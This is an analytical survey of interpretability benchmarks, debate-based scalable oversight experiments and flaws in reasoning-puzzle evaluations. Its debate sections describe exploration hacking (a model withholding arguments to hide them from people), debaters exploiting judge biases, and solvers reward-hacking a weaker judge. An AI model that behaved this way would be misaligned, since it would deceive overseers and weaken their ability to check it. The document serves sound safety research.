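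The ground truth is less reliable under other interventions. In several networks, setting an unassigned component to zero often changed the answer, although many researchers distrust this test because zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. Replacing all the unassigned components at once with their average activity left accuracy on the classification tasks between 63% and 100%. Step 5 also swaps only one unassigned component at a time, so another could learn to act as a backup. To discourage this, the researchers swapped a random selection of unassigned components together for 69 later networks, but not for the 16 networks on which they compared the circuit-finding methods.

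### Which method did best?

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit a higher score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. ACDC did best overall. The table's middle column gives the probability that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's, with ties counted as half.

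| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.03 |

The first two gaps are large, but the other two fall below the researchers' own threshold for a small effect. Their conclusion that ACDC is substantially better than both forms of subnetwork probing therefore holds only against the node version. Still, Conmy and colleagues' tests, which relied largely on human-found circuits, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

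Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how InterpBench's networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap test. This would hurt a method that relies on the gradient at a single point, while averaging over several points might help. Gupta and colleagues make a lower-bound argument for the benchmark, which they call a worst-case analysis. But if ordinary language models have more useful gradients, InterpBench is a harder test of attribution patching than they are.

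### MIB: known circuits beside real models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests circuit-finding methods both on a network with a known IOI circuit, trained in the style of InterpBench, and on four language models whose circuits nobody knows, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks for the language models are IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

On the known circuit, they scored methods by AUROC. On the language models, they could only ask whether the circuit behaves like the whole model when everything outside it takes its activity from an altered input. They define the *faithfulness* of a circuit C in a network N as

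*f* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(N) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(∅) is the result when every component takes its activity from the altered input. For example, if *m* is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, then *f* is 7/8. They calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and average its distance from 1, weighted by size. A score of zero means the circuits match the model perfectly.

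The results below are all for IOI.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, using average activity for the swap | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
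| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching had the best result on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow, or that testing edges one at a time doesn't predict the effect of removing many together. But too few examples should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not down to 0.28, so the small sample is unlikely to be the full explanation. ACDC also makes exact swaps, but it removes edges as it goes, so its later tests reflect earlier removals.

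Faithfulness and recovery of the true circuit therefore don't always go together. Swapping in average activity gave the second-best AUROC on the known circuit but much less faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small. Part of this difference arises because the faithfulness test swaps in activity from altered inputs, which favours methods that search the same way. Small differences in AUROC are also weak evidence because they come from a single network, on which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected average of 0.5.

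Later work has mostly improved faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to MIB. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training data. Several of the new methods matched or slightly beat the best earlier faithfulness scores, with distances of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small, for example. But the results don't include scores for the new methods on the known circuit, so we can't tell whether they are also better at finding the true algorithm.

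In MIB's other track, researchers start with a proposed algorithm, such as addition with a carried one, and look for where the model stores that algorithm's variables. A method trained with the proposed algorithm as a guide did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw activations. Even if the proposed algorithm fits the model well, another might fit equally well.

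### Same task, different algorithms

Researchers can know exactly what a network should compute without knowing how it does so. For example, small networks learn at least two algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The network that Nanda examined uses a procedure much like turning a clock hand. To add 9 and 5 on a twelve-hour clock, it starts at 9 and turns five hours further, which gives 2. If α and β are the angles that stand for the two numbers, the network can find the new position with identities such as

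cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that do something else. These networks average the two positions instead of adding the angles. The point halfway between 9 and 5 on the clock face lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 on the clock. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 1, directly opposite 7. In general, the midpoint is

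cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can read the answer from the line. This fails for pairs such as 10 and 4, which are opposite each other and have their midpoint at the centre. A network can get around the problem by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders.

Both procedures give correct answers, and small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can determine which one it learns. If a circuit-finding method correctly identified the second procedure, a researcher who assumed that all such networks use the first would count the result as a failure.

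### Many explanations for one network

Many explanations may fit even a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

In the network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways that were consistent with their activity, for a total of 45,543 readings. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every swap test. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

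The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in any gate or location. Of the 24 readings they list for one circuit in another XOR network, the first two differ only in the final gate. The two versions of that gate give different answers only when both inputs are 0, which never happens in that circuit. Many of the 45,543 readings may be near-duplicates of this kind. The matches for both candidate algorithms are more worrying, because swap tests were supposed to tell algorithms apart.

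The problem got worse as the networks grew. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off after four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

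The researchers acknowledge that these networks differ greatly from language models, and that the problem may not affect larger networks in the same way. They argue that anyone who thinks it disappears should show why. They note that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a model.

Their results are also relevant to InterpBench, which uses swap tests to establish its ground truth. A network that passes all the tests for the chosen algorithm might also pass them for another. Step 5 of the training requires that unassigned components not affect the answer. This rules out many alternative locations for the algorithm, but the assigned components could still be interpreted differently. InterpBench is therefore better suited to checking which components a method finds than to checking the method's explanation of what they do.

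### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A tool for explaining a network can also introduce an algorithm that the network doesn't use. A *transcoder* is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Researchers can study the transcoder's sparse units instead of the original layer. This is useful only if the transcoder and the layer compute the output in the same way.

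Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, tests this with a layer that turns every number in its input into its absolute value. It does this exactly with two units per number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For *x* = −0.7, the first unit gives 0 and the second 0.7. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, most of whose numbers could be zero, it learned almost exactly these units.

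He then made one input appear again and again. This input, *p*, has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. With *p* making up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra unit that contributes

*p* · ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

to the output, where λ and *b* are learned numbers. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2. For the input *p*, the product *p*·*x* is 3, so the unit's activity is 1 and it outputs *p*, which is correct. For most other inputs, *p*·*x* is below 2 and the unit stays off. The transcoder also adjusted the ordinary units for the first three positions so that they no longer respond to *p*.

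This happens because there is a penalty on active units, and the new mechanism needs only one for *p* instead of the original three. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often *p* was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

The transcoder's output for *p* is right, but the layer has no special mechanism for *p*, so a researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised *p*. The transcoder could also fail on unfamiliar inputs. With the numbers above, doubling *p* should double the output to 2 in each of the first three positions, but the memorising unit alone would give 4.

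### Matching how the output changes

Olah's proposed remedy compares the two mechanisms' *Jacobians*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, changing the first number affects only the first output. In the memorising unit, it affects all three. For λ = 1, the parts of the two Jacobians that cover these positions are

| | Original layer at *p* | Memorising unit at *p* |
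|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The outputs at *p* are identical, but six of the nine entries differ. Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training, equal to the sum of the squared differences between the Jacobians:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖².

Calculating every entry would take a lot of compute for a real model, so he estimated the sum by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results.

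With this penalty, the memorising unit disappeared, although the ordinary units for the first three positions remained slightly distorted. In principle, a transcoder could get around the penalty by using barely active units with very large weights, which would change its Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active units made this harder.

The remedy may be less suitable for language models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features, activating it produces one large effect in the Jacobian and perhaps nine small ones that are only side effects of superposition. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would also copy those side effects. Olah therefore recommends only a partial match, and he describes all his results as very preliminary.

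## Is the oversight scheme at fault, or its training?

Debate is a way to check a model's answers without looking inside the model. Two AI systems compete to convince a weaker judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of this game, but the models learned almost nothing. The scheme may be unsound, or this attempt at training may have gone wrong.

### How debate is supposed to work

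Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Training rewards the debaters for winning. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

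The judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, she is claiming that there are 75 in the upper half, which has only 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only needs to add, subtract and check that number. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

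### What must hold besides the rules

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, using the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They list several assumptions separately, which is useful because an experiment can fail when any one of them is false.

Debate works only if the debaters find the good arguments. It is supposed to produce honesty at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy, but gradient descent may get stuck before it reaches one. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but one of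 their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding much back.

The judge must be competent. Random errors should average out over training, but debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one for human judges only. The second paper also reviews earlier work, in which short debates failed to improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.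 This held for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4.

The question must also have an answer that a debate can reach. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise the debaters would have to answer even hopeless questions, and nobody could tell those answers from good ones. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements.

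### Guan and Hou's experiment

An honest debater can lose even with a good judge because of the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the false step.

Guan and Hou tested prover–estimator debate, a version designed to avoid this problem. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is badly wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator can doubt an argument without finding the mistake in it. It can give each of a hundred steps a probability of 0.99, and if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.37.

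But if the estimator had given 0.999 instead of 0.99, the chance would have been 0.90. An argument this sensitive to small changes in the estimates is unstable, and the honest prover has to find a more robust one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves that an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable steps can always win. It also proves that an honest estimator, with about as much computation as its opponent, can win on average against a dishonest prover. If an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which Buhl and colleagues consider safe but not very useful if it happens often.

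Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each game began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. When the players reached a claim simple enough to check, a larger language model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked it several times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth.

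Both players started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In every round, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score,

(*y* − *p*)²,

where *p* is its probability for a subclaim and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The prover learned by GRPO, but only in every fifth round, so it had at most twenty updates. A penalty also discouraged it from moving far from the starting model.

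The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the starting model barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample game, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5.

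Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The theory describes how the players would behave at equilibrium, but gradient training doesn't bring them to that equilibrium. They call the failures structural and deny that scale or implementation explains them. But they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. Most of their results have at least one other explanation.

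| Result | Guan and Hou's explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator doesn't improve | Probabilities for claims in ordinary language are hard to learn | The model can't follow such long passages, or the checker's labels are wrong |
| Subclaims drift from the original claim | The arguments lack the stability that the theory requires | The starting model can't break down an argument, and no reward directly teaches it to |
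| The prover hardly changes | The reward gives it too little to learn from | It had few updates and a penalty for changing |
| The prover's reward is mostly negative | The prover fails to exploit the estimator's mistakes | Some games start from a wrong answer, for which even the theory predicts a negative reward if the estimator is good |

The flat divergence is the biggest problem for the paper's diagnosis that the agents converge to degenerate strategies, because a prover that has hardly changed from its starting point hasn't converged to anything. Showing that gradient training leads to a bad equilibrium would require a run in which the prover changes a lot and ends up playing badly.

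The accuracy of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator that always output "true" would also score 0.6. Guan and Hou describe comparisons with a model that answers directly and with ordinary debate, both using equal computing power, but they give results for neither. If ordinary debate had also failed with the same small models, the prover–estimator rules would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

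This is the Duhem-Quine problem again, since a prediction failed and any of many assumptions could be wrong. Guan and Hou's plan for future work would remove several of these assumptions. They want to start with claims that a program can check, including synthetic tasks, and to train the estimator by itself before pairing it with a prover.

### A training run that worked

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient training can work for a simpler form of debate. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, another argued that the solution was wrong, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. Neither the debaters nor the judge had access to the answer key during training.

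Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. The same model reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The peak rose only slightly, but staying accurate for longer matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

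To get this result, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, which kept the two players stable, and limit the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A team that had stopped there could have concluded that debate doesn't work. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The learning rate is part of the training, but a word limit is a rule of the game, so the early failure is evidence against the scheme without a word limit.

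This success is evidence against any general claim that gradient training cannot make debate work, but it doesn't refute Guan and Hou, because they tested a recursive game with an estimator.

### Pixels instead of arguments

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a proper debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on images instead of text, using handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to claim the right digit and the other a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six. The judge, a small network trained beforehand to recognise digits from random bright pixels, then chose between the two claims.

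| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy if the liar need not commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and counted the honest debater as the winner only if it beat all nine. This makes the comparison fairer than it may look, given that the judge chooses among ten digits without debate but only between two with it.

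The benefit depends on the game's rules. When the liar could change its story during the game (last column), most of the benefit disappeared with four pixels and about half with six.

The image game has no language, so debaters can't make vague claims or mislead through wording. They also can't lie about a pixel, and every image has a right answer. The debaters weren't trained. They chose their moves by tree search, which tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge itself to score them, so a bad learning rate or too few updates could not make them miss a good move. The result is good evidence that honesty can win under these rules when both sides play well, but it doesn't show whether training would teach debaters to play well.

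Some of the remaining failures probably come from the game itself. The liar did best when it passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could disprove an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where the 8 should be bright, but the rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels.

### Graphs, code and a change of training

The first experiment in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) adds training back but still leaves out language. The task is to decide whether two graphs, each with about ten points joined by lines, are the same apart from how they are drawn or labelled. A weak verifier exchanges messages with one or two stronger provers, and all of them learn by reinforcement learning. The researchers could control how well the verifier would do alone, because the number of layers in its network limits which graphs it can tell apart.

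The verifier became almost perfect with a single prover and several rounds of messages, but it didn't improve with debate. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, which has an easy solution for a verifier with one prover. The verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably the same. This strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

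So the cause of debate's failure is uncertain, even though the task had exact answers and involved no language. The rules may be unsuitable for comparing graphs, or the networks may not have learned a strategy that would have worked. Searching for the best moves instead of training networks to play, as in the image game, could help distinguish these explanations.

A second experiment came closer to doing so, although it used language models and real programming problems. GPT-4o helped a weaker verifier, GPT-4o mini, decide whether a program was correct or contained a small planted bug. Researchers trained both models by *expert iteration*, which means fine-tuning them on their own successful attempts. Under debate, the verifier accepted too few programs. The training made this worse because it kept only the attempts in which the verifier had judged correctly. A verifier that rarely accepts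 programs is right mostly when it rejects buggy ones, so the next round had even fewer examples of acceptance.

The researchers then replaced the verifier's guess with the correct label in some training examples, and reduced the share of these examples over time. Under every protocol, the verifier became less likely to get a program wrong in all ten attempts, and debate did particularly well. Average accuracy changed little, rising for some protocols and falling for others. Since the rules of each game stayed the same, part of debate's weakness in the worst cases had come from its training.

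### Selecting arguments instead of learning them

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, still used language models but did not update their weights. Instead, it used *best-of-N* selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The tasks were programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, all with solutions that a program can check.

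For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fifty solutions, fifty critiques of each solution and twenty rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely each solution was to be correct after reading the exchange. If the judge's scores rank N solutions from 1 (worst) to N (best), then the best of *n* random draws is the solution with rank *r* with probability

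(*r*/N)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With fifty solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. By changing the number of draws, *n*, the researchers could strengthen the solver without affecting the critic. They strengthened the critic in the same way, favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most. Then they checked whether the selected solutions were correct.

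Selecting programs by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. These effects did not require a strong critic. Choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference to accuracy.

This null result is weak evidence that training the critic is useless. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected more strongly. On some tasks, an ordinary critic already brought accuracy close to its maximum, so a better one could add little. The critics also wrote without any hidden reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

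On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula to predict how many steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a graph. For a graph with a centre joined to two outer points, the formula gave 6. A weak critic accepted 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critic claimed that the true answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

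The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a critique with a false calculation, which Arcadia Alignment presents as a successful counterexample. Starting at the centre, the walk takes one step to reach an outer point. From there, it takes two steps to return to the centre and move out again, and half the time it ends up back at the same outer point. The expected number of steps to reach the other outer point, E, is therefore 2 + E/2, which gives 4. Adding the first step makes 5. With a checkable task, we can tell whether the final answer is correct, but not whether the judge believed it for a good reason.

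A follow-up comment on the study offers another explanation for the null result. Extra critiques can make the average of the judge's scores more reliable, or they can supply one especially damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique mattered very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

Arcadia Alignment argues that doing well under selection is necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work with RL. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful for the critic, because selection chooses among arguments the model can already produce, whereas RL may teach it new ones. RL may also teach the solver tricks that work on many questions, and a stronger critic might be needed only after the solver has learned them. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate's main benefit appeared over many steps of training.

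### Random graphs of claims

*Synthetic scalable oversight*, a technique proposed in 2026, removes language and large models but keeps reinforcement learning. It replaces a real problem with a random graph of claims and trains tiny agents to explore it. Experiments on questions with known answers can't show how a protocol would behave on much larger problems, and proofs about debate need assumptions, such as stability, that are hard to check in practice. With a random graph, the experimenter can make the problem as large as they like and still know every answer.

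So far, the researchers have run this only for collaboration in mathematics. Their graph has one point for each theorem and another for its negation. A link between two points represents how much a proof of one would help prove the other. A standard random process generates the graph, giving a few theorems many links and most theorems few. The agents must prove or disprove certain theorems, called targets, as quickly as possible.

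An agent sees only a few theorems at a time. It can attempt a proof, propose a new theorem, or estimate whether a theorem is true and what would help to prove it. It can also publish its results and send signals to the other agents. The program uses the graph to determine whether each attempt succeeds, so the agents don't need to understand mathematics. The agents have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of full training runs take minutes on eight GPUs.

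At that speed, the researchers could search for a good way to reward the agents. They call a set of reward rules a mechanism, and represent each one by a network with fewer than 500 parameters. The network keeps a running record of three numbers for each pairing of an agent with a published theorem. It calculates a reward and an updated record from these numbers, two signals from the agent, and six facts about the situation, such as whether the theorem is a target and whether this agent has just proved it. One mechanism might work like a bounty on a useful lemma, and another might reward an agent for having first proposed it.

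The search algorithm kept a population of mechanisms, trained agents under each one, and used the more successful mechanisms to produce new candidates. After about 4,000 mechanisms, the best one scored higher than three that the researchers had designed by hand, on a measure that counted solved targets and gave more weight to earlier solutions. One of the hand-designed mechanisms rewarded the whole team for each target, another used a prediction market, and the third rewarded any proof at all. The researchers say they can't easily interpret the winning mechanism. The comparison also favored it, because it came from a long search while only one version of each hand-made design was tested.

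The mathematics experiment shows that a search can find effective rewards for cooperation in this simulated world. It does not test debate, because a proof in the simulation either succeeds or fails, so there is no weak judge to mislead and no reward for a persuasive falsehood.

For debate, the researchers have only a proposal. Each node in a graph would be a claim, and the links would describe how the judge thinks the claims affect one another. Two debaters who can see the whole graph would take turns revealing claims, and the judge would calculate the probability of the disputed claim from the revealed part alone. The right answer would be the probability the judge would calculate from the whole graph.

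An example with invented numbers shows what such an experiment could measure. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Alice has one argument that multiplies the odds in her favour by 4, while Bob has two independent arguments that multiply them by 1/3 and 1/2. If each can reveal one argument, the final odds are 4/3, and Alice wins with a probability of 0.57. If the judge heard all three arguments, the odds would be 2/3 and her probability only 0.40. The short debate gives the wrong answer even though both debaters make their best move, so training is not the cause. If a longer debate allowed the right answer but trained agents still missed it, the training would be the likely cause.

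The proposal can't test whether the judge is competent, because it defines the truth as whatever the judge would believe after hearing every argument. If the judge is systematically biased, the biased conclusion counts as correct in the graph. The simulation also gives every claim a definite probability, so it leaves out questions that have no answer. The researchers propose a more elaborate version in which a search also designs the debate's rules, and another in which the agents can run simulated experiments with predetermined results.

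Making the random graphs realistic is the most important part of the method and the hardest, according to its proposers. A debate protocol, for example, might do very well when related arguments form tight clusters and badly when they don't. Real collections of theorems are an unreliable guide to how the graphs should look, because mathematicians rarely record useless results or several proofs of the same theorem. If the simulation left out the useless theorems, rewarding agents for any proof would look like a much better mechanism than it is.

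The researchers also have not yet paired their tiny trained agents with real language models. In such a test, the agents would choose what to prove or propose, and the language models would do the work that the simulation now imitates. For debate, the most important next step would be to check whether protocols rank in the same order in the simulation as in natural-language experiments.

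## Can a toy task introduce confounds of its own?

Toy domains remove many of the unknowns of natural data, but someone has to write the generator, instructions and scoring program, and a mistake in any of them is a new confound. Wu and colleagues introduced one in RandomCalculation by changing the reward along with the task. Other faults are harder to notice because the task still looks clean and the scores reasonable.

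### Puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They preferred puzzles to mathematics benchmarks partly because they suspected contamination. Models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, although people had scored higher on the newer questions.

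The researchers could make each of their four puzzles harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

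On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below the 64,000-token limit. Including a solution procedure in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current models may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Puzzles with more than three pairs used a three-person boat, which cannot get six or more pairs across. The scoring program counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly called them impossible would have scored zero.

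Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, had proved this for an older version of the puzzle, in which the agents are jealous husbands and the actors their wives. Her proof lists every position the travellers can reach. Her description of the safe positions also leads to a shorter argument:

1. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, because otherwise they would be with someone else's. Each bank then holds only complete pairs.
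2. The boat cannot take six agents at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks.
3. The trip that first brings this about carries at most three agents, so there are at most three pairs on the far bank when it ends.
4. Someone has to row back. To keep the pairs complete, one whole pair must return, since a boat for three has no room for two pairs. That leaves at most two pairs on the far bank. (The only alternative is for all the agents to go back, which undoes the progress.)
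5. The next trip can bring one pair over, but then one pair must return again.
6. The only way out of this loop is for all the agents on the near bank to cross together. There are at least four of them, and the boat holds three.

With five pairs, only three agents remain at the last step, so they can cross together and the puzzle has a solution.

Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They reply that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onwards, that the shortest solution for three pairs takes 11 trips, and that the first illegal move typically came at about the fourth trip. Neither an unsolvable puzzle nor a long solution can explain those failures.

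But another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave it only solvable puzzles, ten times each. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty, so the success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, and repeating this takes everyone over in 197 trips. The answer is long, but the model needs to find only one simple pattern.

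### Did long answers cause the Hanoi failures?

Lawsen's other main objection was that Tower of Hanoi solutions may be too long for the models to write. At about ten tokens a move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the models' output limit. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

But the models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it wrongly assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen now suggests instead that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

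This may explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

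The scoring could also create an apparent collapse. A single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so a model that gets each move right with probability *q* solves the puzzle with probability

*q*^(2ᴺ − 1).

If *q*, the probability that the model makes each move correctly, is 0.99, the model succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine. Its accuracy drops to almost nothing even though it is as reliable at each move with nine disks as with five.

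However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. The model was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, it made a mistake on fewer than 0.2% of its moves. At that rate, it would get past move 50 of the eight-disk puzzle more than nine times in ten, but its first mistake typically came around that move.

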